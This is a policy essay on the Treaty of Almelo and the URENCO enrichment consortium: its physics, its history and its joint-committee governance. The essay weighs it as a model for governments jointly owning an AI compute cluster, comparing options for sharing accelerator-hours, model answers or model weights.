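# URENCO's multinational uranium enrichment consortium as a template for shared AI compute

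## Uranium enrichment and why three governments pooled it

URENCO is a company that enriches uranium for nuclear power stations. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set it up under the Treaty of Almelo, signed on 4 March 1970, and it now runs plants at Capenhurst in England, Almelo in the Netherlands, Gronau in Germany and Eunice in New Mexico. The British and Dutch states each own a third of it, and two German energy companies, RWE and E.ON, share the remaining third. The machines that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for an atomic bomb, so besides the usual terms of a joint company, the founders had to agree on who could know how the machines work, where they could be located and who would inspect them. Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) would have several governments jointly own a large computing centre, and those governments would have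 to settle many of the same questions.

### Enrichment and the gas centrifuge

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. Only 0.711 percent is uranium-235, the slightly lighter form that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, to a few percent for most reactor fuel and to about 90 percent for weapons. Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent is called low-enriched uranium (LEU), and uranium at 20 percent or more is called highly enriched uranium (HEU). The two forms of uranium behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to separate them by weight. This is hard because plants handle uranium as a gas, uranium hexafluoride, whose molecules differ in weight by less than one percent.

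The first big plants used gaseous diffusion, in which pumps push the gas past porous walls and the lighter molecules pass through slightly faster. Each stage enriches the gas very little, so a plant needs many stages. VCDNP's *NPT Briefing Book 2019 Section Two* (2019), a handbook from a disarmament centre in Vienna, gives roughly 1,200 stages for reactor fuel and 4,000 for weapons uranium, with an electricity supply of hundreds of megawatts.

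A gas centrifuge does the same job with much less power. It is a thin cylinder that spins in a vacuum at very high speed. The heavier molecules crowd towards the wall, the gas nearer the axis becomes slightly richer in uranium-235, and small tubes draw off the two streams separately. One machine enriches the gas only slightly, so engineers connect many of them into a cascade, in which the richer stream from each stage feeds the next. The individual machine does not determine the final level of enrichment. *Profile of World Uranium Enrichment Programs* (Laughter, 2009) points out that the equipment that makes LEU for reactors can also make HEU for weapons.

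Enrichment companies mostly sell effort. The customer supplies the uranium and pays for separative work units (SWU), which measure how much separating the plant has done. The formula is:

SWU = P·V(x_P) + T·V(x_T) − F·V(x_F), with V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

P, T and F are the kilograms of product, tails (the depleted leftovers) and feed, and each x is the share of uranium-235 in that material. The value function, V, is zero for an even mixture of the two forms and grows as the mixture gets closer to pure in either one. The formula therefore measures how much better sorted the uranium is after the process than before.

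Making one kilogram of fuel at 4 percent uranium-235 from natural uranium, with 0.25 percent left in the tails, requires about 8.135 kilograms of feed and leaves 7.135 kilograms of tails. The feed must contain as much uranium-235 as the product and tails combined, so its mass is (0.04 − 0.0025) / (0.00711 − 0.0025). The value function gives 2.924 per kilogram for the product, 5.959 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed. Multiplying each value by its mass, then subtracting the feed from the sum of the product and tails, gives 2.924 + 42.515 − 39.606, or about 5.8 SWU.

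By the same arithmetic, a kilogram at 90 percent takes about 208 SWU. Making it from 4 percent fuel would require about 27 kilograms of that fuel, which would already have taken about 158 of the 208 SWU to produce. Roughly three quarters of the work of making bomb uranium is therefore done by the time the material is ordinary reactor fuel. A RAND memorandum for non-technical readers drew attention to the combination of centrifuges and a wide supply of LEU, which would leave only "a relatively small effort" to make bomb uranium.

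Plant capacity is measured in tonnes of SWU a year, where a tonne is 1,000 SWU. According to Dirk Bannink of the Laka Foundation, a Dutch documentation centre on nuclear energy, 1,000 tonnes can fuel about eight large reactors. URENCO's founders initially planned for 350 tonnes, enough for about three. If used to make uranium for weapons, the same capacity would produce about 1,700 kilograms a year, about sixty times the quantity that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats as sufficient for one bomb.

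Such a plant is also easy to hide. *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015) describes a February 1960 study by Union Carbide, the contractor that ran the American laboratory at Oak Ridge. The study found that a small clandestine centrifuge plant would need about four megawatts. An industrial country such as West Germany or Sweden might produce HEU this way in about five years, and a country with little industry might do so in eight with outside help. The study noted that nobody was yet known to have run even two centrifuges connected together, but the American government took the prospect seriously. That same month, the Atomic Energy Commission's memorandum to the State Department, *Control of and Cooperation in Gas Centrifuge Research and Development Technology* (1960), warned that production plants might soon be within the means of 20 to 30 countries.

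### American supply and American secrecy

In the 1960s, West European electricity companies in practice had to get their enriched uranium from the United States. Washington did not allow its customers to reprocess the spent fuel to extract plutonium, and Bannink counts this among the main reasons European governments wanted their own enrichment. Jack Boureston, writing in Nuclear Engineering International, mentions another worry, that a near-monopoly supplier could one day leave Europe's reactors without fuel. Even Britain, which had its own diffusion plant at Capenhurst, had stopped making highly enriched uranium there in the early 1960s and relied on the Americans for its military supply.

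Meanwhile, the United States was trying to stop centrifuge technology from spreading. In 1954 the occupation authorities in West Germany had refused to let a German firm sell three small centrifuges to Brazil. In 1960 the Secretary of State, Christian Herter, and the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, John McCone, asked the British, Dutch and West German governments to classify their centrifuge research. McCone doubted that this would work, since any industrial country could develop the machine if it chose to, but thought it "worth trying". The West Germans worried that secret uranium research would look like a breach of their promise not to make nuclear weapons. They agreed anyway, and the four governments reached what officials later called a gentlemen's agreement. The United States also restricted access at home. Burr cites a count from late 1966 of 495 Americans cleared for centrifuge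 information, compared with more than 500,000 cleared for nuclear weapons information.

The three European programmes each continued in secret, but they had a lot in common because much of the modern centrifuge derives from the work of Gernot Zippe, an Austrian whom the Soviet Union had captured and put to work on centrifuges after the Second World War. Zippe left the Soviet Union in 1956, joined the German firm Degussa, and worked at the University of Virginia from 1958 to 1960.

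West Germany also had an older line of research, which Wilhelm Groth had begun during the war and continued at Bonn. In 1960 American officials thought the German programme was the most complete in the world. In 1964 the government moved the work into a state company at Jülich.

The Dutch effort was smaller. Jaap Kistemaker began it in December 1954 at a physics research foundation, which pulled out in 1961 because it did not want to do secret work. By 1968 the programme was testing 70 centrifuges at Duivendrecht, half the planned number, because it lacked money. A breach in the gas system, probably on 17 December 1968, made all 70 implode at once. The Dutch were already negotiating with the other two governments, and Bannink writes that they kept the accident secret.

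Britain came late to the centrifuge but had an efficient design by 1966. After two years of tests, it concluded that centrifuges would be cheaper than diffusion and stopped its diffusion research. British engineers had also learned from American ones in the 1960s, when scientists from the two countries developed a centrifuge together (Krige 2012, *Hybrid knowledge*).

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in July 1968. Under it, states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept inspection, and in return they keep the right to civil nuclear energy. West Germany wanted to be sure before it signed that this right included enrichment, and Japan and Australia had raised the same concern. Others worried that a West German enrichment plant, a quarter of a century after the war, would give the country a route to weapons material whatever its government intended.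 The negotiators therefore put the German pilot plant in the Netherlands "for political reasons", as Bannink says.

### From The Hague to Almelo

The talks became public on 22 November 1968, when the British Minister of Technology, Tony Benn, announced in a written answer to Parliament that ministers of the three countries would meet in The Hague three days later (Hansard, 1968). They agreed in London on 11 March 1969 to form a joint enrichment company, and a site at Almelo was bought the next day. This was quick, given that the governments had not finally committed to the project. When a member of Parliament asked in April whether it depended on West Germany signing the NPT, the Foreign Office minister Fred Mulley replied that signing was a matter for the Germans and that there was no final decision yet to go ahead (Hansard, 1969).

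The United States could still have obstructed the plan. A 1955 agreement restricted what Britain could pass on to third countries, and the centrifuge it proposed to give its partners had a bottom end-cap resembling one that British scientists had seen in the United States during the 1960–1965 exchange. The Americans withheld a favourable answer for nearly a year. The British let them inspect the centrifuge, and in August 1969 the Atomic Energy Commission's *Letter to Chairman, JCAE on UK Gas Centrifuge* (1969) explained to Congress why the Commission would not formally object.

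The Commission reasoned that forcing the British to redesign their machine would almost certainly lead them to a better one. Their design was well behind the American one, and the Americans had stopped using the end-cap, though the British did not know it. Left alone, the British would probably keep the old design for at least five years, which suited the United States both because it wanted to limit proliferation and because it was a rival seller of enriched uranium. The Americans had also been assuring the West Germans that the NPT permitted civil enrichment, and obstructing a civil project would have made that assurance less credible. The Commission added that it might not be able to stop the project anyway. The Americans tolerated the project more than they welcomed it, although the National Security Archive's *History of Nuclear Nonproliferation Policy Detailed in New Collection* calls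 their government "moderately supportive" and adds that it saw the venture as a good example of European cooperation.

West Germany signed the NPT on 28 November 1969. On 19 December, Benn presented the terms to the House of Commons, along with a statement agreed by the three governments (Hansard, 1969). One joint company, headquartered in Britain, would own and operate the plants. Another, headquartered in West Germany, would design and build them and manufacture the centrifuges. The plants would be at Capenhurst and Almelo. Each would reach 50 tonnes of SWU a year during 1972, and their combined capacity would grow to 350 as demand rose. A committee of the three governments would supervise the companies on matters such as secrecy and inspection, and its decisions would have to be unanimous.

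The ministers signed the treaty at Almelo on 4 March 1970, the day before the NPT came into force. Britain ratified it on 26 March 1971 and the Netherlands on 18 June, and West Germany's ratification brought it into force on 19 July. The partners began to pool their technology that September. Their first commercial plants opened in 1977, Capenhurst on 15 September and Almelo on 25 October. By then the expected boom in nuclear power had faded. The founding programme was small by today's standards. A single extension at Almelo that Urenco (2023) approved in December 2023 adds about 750 tonnes, more than twice the whole founding programme.

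### What each government wanted

The three governments shared some aims. The preamble, as printed in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), refers to the rapid growth then expected in nuclear power, the need for a substantial European capacity to fuel it, and European economic integration. All three had existing work to build on, and together they could spread the cost of development and start with a larger market. Each government also had its own reasons for joining, which differed from the others'.

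Britain needed the fuel soonest. Benn told the Commons that demand was rising fastest in Britain, that centrifuges would be cheaper than diffusion, and that doing the work at home would help the balance of payments. Britain was trying to join the Common Market, and Benn said that the agreement had no bearing on that argument, but the official papers suggest otherwise. *Spinning into Europe* (Schrafstetter and Twigge, 2002) uses them to show that the Wilson government treated the centrifuge as a tool of its European policy. The government hoped that limiting the project to the Dutch and the West Germans would weaken France's leading position in Europe and loosen the tie between Paris and Bonn. It was also prepared to accept serious friction with Washington to get a European supply of fuel. The agreement's preamble fits this reading rather well, since it declares the three governments ready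 to fold their collaboration into "an enlarged European community".

Britain was also the only one of the three with nuclear weapons, and it seems to have kept the option of military use. When it asked URENCO in June 2026 to help with fuel for military reactors, the Dutch foreign minister told parliament that Britain had reserved the right at the founding to use the technology for national defence. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026) finds it unclear whether anyone wrote the reservation down at the time, though the treaty's wording leaves room for it.

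Judging by what it accepted, West Germany seems to have been attracted by the legitimacy of a joint project. It had the engineers and was going to need the fuel, but it could not easily build an enrichment plant alone without alarming its neighbours. The treaty gave it a third of the business and the headquarters of the company that would design the machines. In exchange, it went without a plant on its own territory for the time being. This did not last very long. By February 1979, according to Hansard (1979), the three governments had agreed to a centrifuge assembly plant at Gronau, just inside West Germany, and an enrichment plant to follow it.

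Dutch motives are less well documented but easier to guess. The Dutch programme could afford only half of its test machines and then lost those, so it was not going to reach industrial scale by itself. The treaty gave the Netherlands one of the first two plants and a share equal to those of two much larger countries. Not everyone in the Netherlands welcomed this. In May 1970 a youth camp at Almelo drew 2,500 people, and one of its main themes was a protest under the slogan "No A-bomb via Almelo".

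It is uncertain how far non-proliferation motivated the governments. In a joint statement in December 1969, they called the venture a substantial contribution to non-proliferation, and the claim has some logic. If West Germany was going to enrich uranium, its neighbours would know more about a plant they partly owned than about one they did not. British ministers also cared a good deal about getting West Germany into the NPT. Bannink, whose history belongs to a project run with groups that campaign against URENCO's plants, argues that an enrichment industry kept the option of a bomb open. The SWU figures show that this was technically true, but the case that the governments intended it is weaker, because in their treaty with each other they agreed not to help any state without nuclear weapons to acquire them, and two of the three signatories were such states.

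Two days before the signing, a British minister assured Parliament that "stringent security and safeguarding arrangements" in the agreement should allay any concern (Hansard, 1970). But within six years A. Q. Khan, a metallurgist at a Dutch subcontractor, had left for Pakistan with centrifuge designs.

### Four terms from AI

An AI model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text, images or other data how to produce language, computer code and much else. Compute is the computing capacity used to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from accelerators, specialised chips that perform huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time, which companies install by the tens of thousands in data centres. Training produces a set of weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished model. The weights are stored in an ordinary but very large computer file, and anyone with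 a copy and enough compute can run the model. A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time, so the models that qualify change as the technology improves.

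## What a shared AI cluster would pool, and how far compute resembles uranium

Several groups of researchers have proposed that governments build advanced AI together. They usually cite Airbus, the F-35 fighter and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as precedents. Only Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, compares the plan with an enrichment plant, and he does so in a single paragraph. Most claims about URENCO's counterparts in AI must therefore be inferred from the treaty and from how enrichment works.

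### The proposals

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a partnership between the American government, its allies and the leading Western AI companies. The partners would jointly buy accelerators and train a frontier model on them. The cluster would be in the United States, protected by American security agencies. The American government would make the decisions, though allies could object and, as a last resort, leave. Belfield considers giving each state a vote but doubts that the United States would accept it, since a consensus rule could produce gridlock and a majority could overrule the Americans.

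The partnership could keep the weights and let users in the member states send requests to the model over the internet. Alternatively, it could send the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each state, which would adapt the model and offer it to local users. Belfield compares sending out the weights to shipping low-enriched uranium from a central enrichment plant to power stations. Inspectors check that nobody diverts nuclear material from power stations, and someone would similarly have to check that licensees do not copy the model or retrain it for dangerous purposes.

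Other proposals leave out the United States to reduce dependence on it. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) is a memo for "bridge powers", countries with good researchers and some compute, but too little to keep up alone. It estimates that the United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI compute, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent. The bridge powers would pool machines, staff and data in a few core facilities, fewer than one per member. The partnership might start by renting compute, but the memo advises it to avoid machines that are foreign-owned or outside the member states. The founders would decide what to do with the weights. They could license the models, run them centrally, publish them or do some of each. The memo assumes licensing only for illustration.

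In August 2026, after Europe had briefly lost access to a leading American model, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, writing from Uppsala, renewed the case for a multinational partnership. On 2 June the AI company Anthropic had given several organisations, including NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Claude Mythos 5, which is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Ten days later the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, and it did not lift the order until 1 July. *Access is Not Safety* proposes starting with a few countries, each contributing what it has, which in Sweden's case includes plentiful low-carbon electricity. Members would have guaranteed access to the partnership's models and a say in how it trained and tested them. The accelerators could stay in their own countries, with separate data centres training the same model through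 distributed training. The paper does not specify who would hold the weights.

The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* proposes a more centralised institution, estimated to cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. It would be an EU body controlled by a board of national political representatives, with Britain, Switzerland and Canada as founding members from outside the EU. Sensitive work would happen at one central site, and other countries would host further computing hubs. The institution would publish its models until that became too risky, then license the weights to vetted firms in return for funding. It would keep the most dangerous models to itself and only answer requests. Full members would pay more, vote and have access to the sensitive models, while partial members would get less-sensitive research and cloud-based products.

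*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes leaving more under national control. A joint Public AI Company would coordinate the members' compute and handle pre-training, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of general data. National companies or laboratories would then adapt the model to local languages and needs, own the adapted version and run it in local data centres. The paper compares these organisations to national airlines, which buy Airbus planes and operate them under their own flags. It proposes starting with four laboratories, since twenty would be too many to coordinate.

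The oldest and most drastic of these proposals is *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), which would give a single, extremely secure facility a worldwide monopoly on developing advanced AI. Signatory states would forbid anyone else to train a model with more than about 10^24 floating-point operations, the elementary calculations researchers count to measure training. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4, released the same year, took twenty times as many. The consortium would hold the model weights and vet its research before sharing it, even with member states. Members would receive benefits such as medical discoveries, and later a share of the economic gains. The paper does not discuss whether governments could be persuaded to agree to such a ban.

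### What Europe is already building

The EU and participating countries already pool public money for supercomputers through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC). One of these, Jupiter in Germany, has about 24,000 accelerators. In July 2026, EuroHPC invited bids for much larger sites, which the EU calls AI gigafactories. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that there will be up to seven. Four would have at least 75,000 accelerators each, and three would have at least 100,000 each. The headline investment is €30 billion, but the EU has firmly committed only about €1 billion so far.

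Private consortia, which may include public bodies, will build and run the gigafactories and must raise most of the money. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), the EU and participating states will commit in advance to buying computing time once a site is running. The EU can commit up to 17 percent of the cost of the computing equipment, and the states must at least match its commitment. If they only match it, public purchases will total at most about a third of that cost. The operators can sell the remaining capacity to anyone, including the large American cloud companies that the EU is trying to rely on less. According to Open Future's *Council Regulation amending the EuroHPC Regulation* (2026), the EU plans to pass its share of the computing time on to European startups.

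The timetable has slipped. Abecassis and colleagues were counting on five gigafactories by 2027, but Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) gives a target of mid-2028 for operation. Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now lists two deadlines, 3 December 2026 and 4 February 2027, because EuroHPC JU extended one part of the tender so that governments could finish their budget procedures. *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*, from the European documentation centre CDE Almería, had reported that the awards would come by early 2027, which now looks difficult for the bids due in February.

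Agence Europe names 18 states that have signed the joint purchasing agreement. Germany is the only one of URENCO's three founders among them. The agreement makes governments customers of the gigafactories, which is a much looser tie than the joint development and supervision under the Treaty of Almelo. The extension shows that national budgets can delay even a joint purchase.

### A cluster belonging to three states

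To test the comparison with URENCO, suppose that states A, B and C own 90,000 accelerators in equal thirds, with 30,000 at one site in each state. The whole cluster would be about the size of one planned gigafactory, and each site would have somewhat more accelerators than Jupiter. If each state's share is spread evenly across the three sites, A owns the equivalent of 10,000 accelerators at home and 20,000 abroad, and it hosts 20,000 that belong to B and C.

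The cluster can supply about 788 million accelerator-hours a year (90,000 accelerators × 8,760 hours), so each state's share is about 263 million. State A could take its share as 30,000 accelerators all year or as all 90,000 for four months. It will prefer the steady supply if it only wants to run finished models for its citizens, but the four-month block if it wants to train a large model, because the model will be ready sooner.

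Suppose each accelerator performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second during training, which is a reasonable rate for Nvidia's H100, a chip that came out in 2022. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds. The whole cluster could then perform:

90,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 2.8 × 10^26 operations

This is about 14 times Belfield's figure for GPT-4 and within the range that Belfield expected in 2024 for the frontier models of 2025. One site would need nine months to do the same work. But Belfield also thought that a frontier training run in 2030 might need 2 × 10^29 operations, which would take the cluster about 176 years. Newer chips would greatly shorten that time, but the three states could not build the cluster once and expect it to stay at the frontier.

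The calculation also treats three sites as if they were one. The enrichment plants at Capenhurst and Almelo worked independently, so two plants of 50 tonnes of SWU a year each gave the company 100. Sites that train the same model have to keep exchanging results, which slows them down. Belfield cites a 2022 experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train this way. With the same penalty, three sites would do the work of only 1.3 to 1.8. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey write that distributed training has improved quickly since 2023, though nobody has yet demonstrated the newer methods at the scale of the largest frontier models. One site per state is politically attractive because every member gets one, as the British and Dutch each got a plant in 1970. But it is technically risky, and Belfield adds that it would make the secrets harder to protect and the training harder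 to monitor.

### What corresponds to what

For a comparison with URENCO, it makes more sense to match the accelerator with the centrifuge than with uranium, the controlled material people usually have in mind. Accelerators and centrifuges are both durable machines that do little until an operator connects thousands of them. The table is based on this match. Belfield matches low-enriched uranium (LEU) with model weights, and the other rows are inferences.

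| Enrichment | Closest counterpart in AI | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium, which the customer supplies | Data and program code, which the user supplies | Enrichment uses up the uranium, but the user can copy data and use it again |
| Gas centrifuge | Accelerator | URENCO's founders developed their own centrifuges, but most states would have to buy accelerators |
| SWU | Accelerator-hours or floating-point operations | A formula fixes the SWU for a given product, but better methods reduce the computing that a given model needs |
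| LEU | Weights of a trained model, or its answers | A reactor uses up its fuel, but a model's weights remain after use |
| HEU | Weights of a model that can do serious harm | HEU begins at 20 percent uranium-235, but no comparable measurement marks a dangerous model |
| Centrifuge know-how | Chip designs, and methods of training models | URENCO's partners held the know-how for their machines, but outside companies hold the chip designs |

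Accelerator-hours would be harder to use in a contract than SWU. For given feed and tails, a kilogram of 4 percent fuel takes the same number of SWU on any machine in any year. But an hour on a 2026 chip provides far more computing than an hour on an H100, and a better training method may get more out of both. If A's treaty right were to a number of hours, the treaty would have to specify the chip and be revised with every generation. A right to a third of the cluster's capacity would last longer.

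URENCO's founders both designed the centrifuges and learned to operate them well, so their know-how corresponds to both chip design and training methods in AI. In a shared cluster, these would probably be held separately, with chip companies keeping the designs and the states developing the training methods. Abecassis and colleagues point out that leading AI laboratories protect these methods mainly as trade secrets, because a patent would have to reveal them.

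### Hours, answers or weights

It is fairly clear what an enrichment company produces, but a shared AI cluster can supply its owners with accelerator-hours, a model's answers or the model's weights. The choice among these affects almost everything else about the institution.

If the members receive computing hours, the joint company works like a utility. Each member brings its own data and code, trains its own model and takes the weights home, without having to show any of them to the other members. This is close to how enrichment companies serve customers who bring their own uranium, and it is also what the gigafactories will offer. The members do not have to agree on what a model should be like, and the company has no model of its own to protect. But it would need to know enough about the members' work to be sure that nobody was using the cluster for something the treaty forbade.

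The drawback is that the three states would pay for three separate models. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a companion article to the Abecassis memo, likens training a model to writing a book, which costs the same however many people read it, and running the model to printing copies. If A, B and C train one model together, they lose some computing power in connecting the sites, but all three can use a model trained on the whole cluster rather than a third of it. Enrichment offers no such gain. URENCO's founders could share research costs and build larger plants, but fuel used in a Dutch reactor could not also be used in a German one. The economic case for pooling is therefore stronger in AI than in enrichment, but only if the members share a model as well as the cluster.

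If the members take answers, the company trains the model, keeps the weights and responds to requests. It needs its own researchers, and its owners have to agree on what the model may be used for. The members also depend on the company every day, because they cannot store answers to questions that have not yet come up. A power station, by contrast, can store fuel and keep running for some time after deliveries stop. A government with authority over the supplier can end access almost immediately, as the order of June 2026 showed. In the hypothetical cluster, each site could run a copy of the model and serve its own state. This would make a cut-off harder, but it would also make it easier for the host government to seize the weights. Keeping the weights central would not fully protect the model either, because users can train another model on its answers, a technique called distillation.

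If each member gets the model's weights, it can run the model on its own accelerators indefinitely, even after leaving the consortium. The other members cannot take the model back, so their only leverage over a departing member is to withhold the next one. Members also have to trust each other's security, because a thief could get the model by stealing any member's copy.

Belfield's comparison with LEU is weakest here. A licensee can copy the model's weights, whereas a power station cannot duplicate its fuel. Most of the separative work needed for bomb uranium has already been done in making reactor fuel, but the buyer still needs centrifuges to do the rest. Someone who receives the weights and wants to retrain the model for harmful purposes starts with nearly all of the expensive training done, and needs far fewer accelerators to continue. Belfield would have licensees supervised because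 of this danger. But preventing misuse would depend more on supervision than it does with LEU, because weights are easier to copy and repurpose.

An institution might also have to change what it gives its members. The one proposed by the Centre for Future Generations would stop publishing weights as models became more dangerous, and might eventually stop licensing them. A state that had joined to receive weights would then get only the models' answers. URENCO's founders did not face this problem in the same form, because uranium enriched to 4 percent does not become more dangerous over time. If A, B and C wanted to share weights, they would do well to agree beforehand on who could end the sharing and what members would get in return.

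### Can anyone withhold compute?

Governments could control enrichment partly because they could keep the necessary equipment and materials from others. Belfield thinks they could do something similar with compute. A frontier data centre is large and hard to hide, and its chips are easy to count. For many steps in the chip supply chain, only one to three companies in the world can do the work. By contrast, each dual-use good on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, through which states coordinate nuclear export controls, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield's paper grew out of an earlier one with Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and others, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which argues that compute is easier to detect, measure and withhold than the data and algorithms that AI also needs.

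AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues against the comparison with uranium. It says that a nuclear chain reaction needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which most countries cannot easily get, and that AI has no such input. (Some reactors run on natural uranium.) Chips come closest, but smugglers have moved advanced Nvidia chips into China on a large scale, Chinese companies may eventually make their own, and better algorithms could reduce the number that a developer needs. Knowledge and finished models spread by copying. The commentary adds that AI has far wider uses than nuclear technology, and that its value increases gradually with performance, whereas a first nuclear weapon changes a state's position at once.

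This makes uranium sound easier to control than it was. In 1960 the United States tried to protect knowledge through secrecy, and even McCone doubted that it would work. The designs Khan took were as easy to copy as other documents. AI Frontiers accepts that export controls on chips can gain time, so the disagreement is about how much. The small number of chip manufacturers supports Belfield's case, but the smuggling weakens it.

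The objection also applies less to a jointly owned company than to a worldwide ban. MAGIC depended on a monopoly, so it could not work if outsiders could get enough chips elsewhere. URENCO never had a monopoly, since it competed with the United States to sell enrichment. Its members needed only to control who used their plants and learned their secrets. A, B and C can likewise decide who uses their 90,000 accelerators, however many chips smugglers move elsewhere.

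But the objection does raise doubts about whether they would want to stay. AI Frontiers suggests that openly available models might be good enough for most commercial and military purposes. If so, C would have little reason to pay for a third of a cluster and accept restrictions on its use. Abecassis and colleagues answer that some licences forbid military use, and that governments will probably stop companies from publishing weights once the models seem dangerous enough. They also say that open models lag behind the best closed ones, by three months for certain capabilities according to one passage and by more than six months overall according to another. If three months is closer to the truth, it seems hard to justify the cluster by the quality of its models, and the better argument would be that nobody outside the partnership could take the models away.

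A more awkward difference for copying URENCO is that AI's value is a matter of degree. Fuel enriched to 4 percent uranium-235 works just as well after a competitor builds a better plant, although the competitor may sell it for less. An AI model, however, becomes relatively less useful when a better one appears. Belfield expects the members of a partnership to decide on a new generation of chips every one or two years, so they would have to agree on new spending far more often than a company whose machines keep making a standard product.

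Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey rely on distributed training to connect accelerators in different countries, and the hypothetical cluster would need it too. But Belfield lists advances in distributed training among the developments that would weaken the case for governing AI through compute, presumably because a developer could then spread a large training run over many smaller sites, which would be harder to find than one large data centre. The technique that would let A, B and C train a model together would also help their competitors and anyone hiding from inspectors.

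## Who owns the plants and who decides

The three states in the hypothetical cluster would have to settle who makes which decisions before they bought any accelerators. URENCO's founders did this by separating supervision from ownership. The three governments supervise the company through a Joint Committee, while a board that answers to the shareholders runs the business. A government can therefore vote on the committee without owning any shares, as Germany does today.

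### The Joint Committee and the board

Article II of the treaty, published in Britain as *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1971), sets out the committee's rules. Each government sends one representative, who has one vote and may bring advisers. All decisions must be unanimous. The chair rotates among the governments every year and has no casting vote.

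Some of the company's plans cannot go ahead until the committee has approved them. It needs approval to:

- transfer centrifuge information outside the three countries, or license anyone to use it there
- export equipment or materials, including enriched uranium
- choose the site of a major installation
- change its founding documents or its composition, which covers changes of ownership

The committee also decides questions about inspection, classification (what is secret and who may see it) and security procedures. It arranges the payment of royalties on patents, approves research that the governments jointly pay for, and interprets the treaty when the company asks. It can also decide on or recommend measures if technical or economic changes are likely to affect the business significantly. Until the first 350 tonnes of capacity were complete, clauses with major financial implications in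 the main contracts between the joint companies needed its approval.

The committee can issue directives on any of these matters, and the company must carry them out. Each directive must rest on a decision under one of the listed headings, so the committee could not order the company to hire a particular manager or cut its prices unless it could justify the order under the broader clause.

The company decides everything else. Urenco's *Governance* describes a board that controls strategy and delegates daily management to executives, who meet the Joint Committee periodically. In March 2026, the German government likewise told members of the Left party who had asked about URENCO's plans that it and its partners supervise the company on non-proliferation, and that business decisions are in principle up to the company (Deutscher Bundestag, *Aktuelle Entwicklungen bei der Uranium Enrichment Company*,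 2026).

Trade with Russia shows how much the URENCO system leaves to the company. URENCO stopped dealing with Russian suppliers in February 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. The German environment ministry called the decision voluntary and said it had no legal basis for forcing the company to end the cooperation. The government also told the Bundestag that it had seen no non-proliferation objection to exporting depleted uranium to Russia. The decision was politically important, but it was largely a commercial one under the URENCO system because it did not involve the spread of weapons technology.

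The host country's regulators also impose limits. The plant at Gronau has a permit for 4,500 tonnes of SWU a year and may not ship uranium enriched above 5 percent. The state of North Rhine-Westphalia oversees its nuclear safety. Even if all three governments wanted a larger plant there, the company would presumably need a new permit.

The boundary between business and supervision is least clear for exports. A contract with a foreign power station is ordinary business, but the delivery needs the committee's approval. The three governments quarrelled over one such contract, with Brazil, in the 1970s.

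### Equal thirds

Article I(3) gives each government the right to take part in the joint companies "on a basis of equality of interest" with the others. Each government can hold the shares itself or nominate commercial companies to do so. Neither the country's size nor the quality of the technology it brought in 1970 affects this right.

URENCO became an English private limited company on 31 August 1971. The British government now owns its third through Enrichment Investments Limited, and the Dutch government owns its third through Ultra-Centrifuge Nederland. E.ON and RWE each own half of the German third through a holding company, Uranit UK. According to *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* (Hibbs and Rengifo, 2013), shares have changed hands at times, but each country's third has always stayed with owners incorporated there.

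Governments hold the votes on the committee, so Britain would keep its vote if it sold all its shares, and E.ON and RWE have no vote however many shares they own. This seems to have worked reasonably well in Germany. Hibbs and Rengifo write that the private German shareholders have not challenged the governments' authority to protect centrifuge information, at least since the mid-1990s.

The British and Dutch governments have a conflict of interest because they own shares in the company and also supervise it. If the Dutch government blocks an export on security grounds, it gives up part of the profit. The German government does not have this conflict, but it also has no shareholder's influence over the board. A shared cluster could follow the German arrangement, with private investors owning part of the business while their government kept the vote on security. That would help states that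 could not afford their full share, provided the investors accepted the government's vetoes from the start.

### The attempted sale of 2013

In 2013 all the owners were prepared to sell, so whether investors would accept such vetoes became a practical question. The British government wanted to sell public assets to reduce the national debt. RWE and E.ON had wanted to sell for more than a decade, and Germany's 2011 decision to phase out nuclear power made them more determined. The Dutch government had said in 2012 that it preferred to keep its third for security reasons, but in May 2013 it agreed to sell too. Dutch officials thought the shares would fetch more if all the owners sold together, because the buyer would then control the company.

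URENCO could supply 16,900 tonnes of SWU a year and had nearly 30 percent of the world market. Some estimates valued it at around $15 billion. The press mentioned possible buyers from Canada, France, Japan, Singapore and South Korea.

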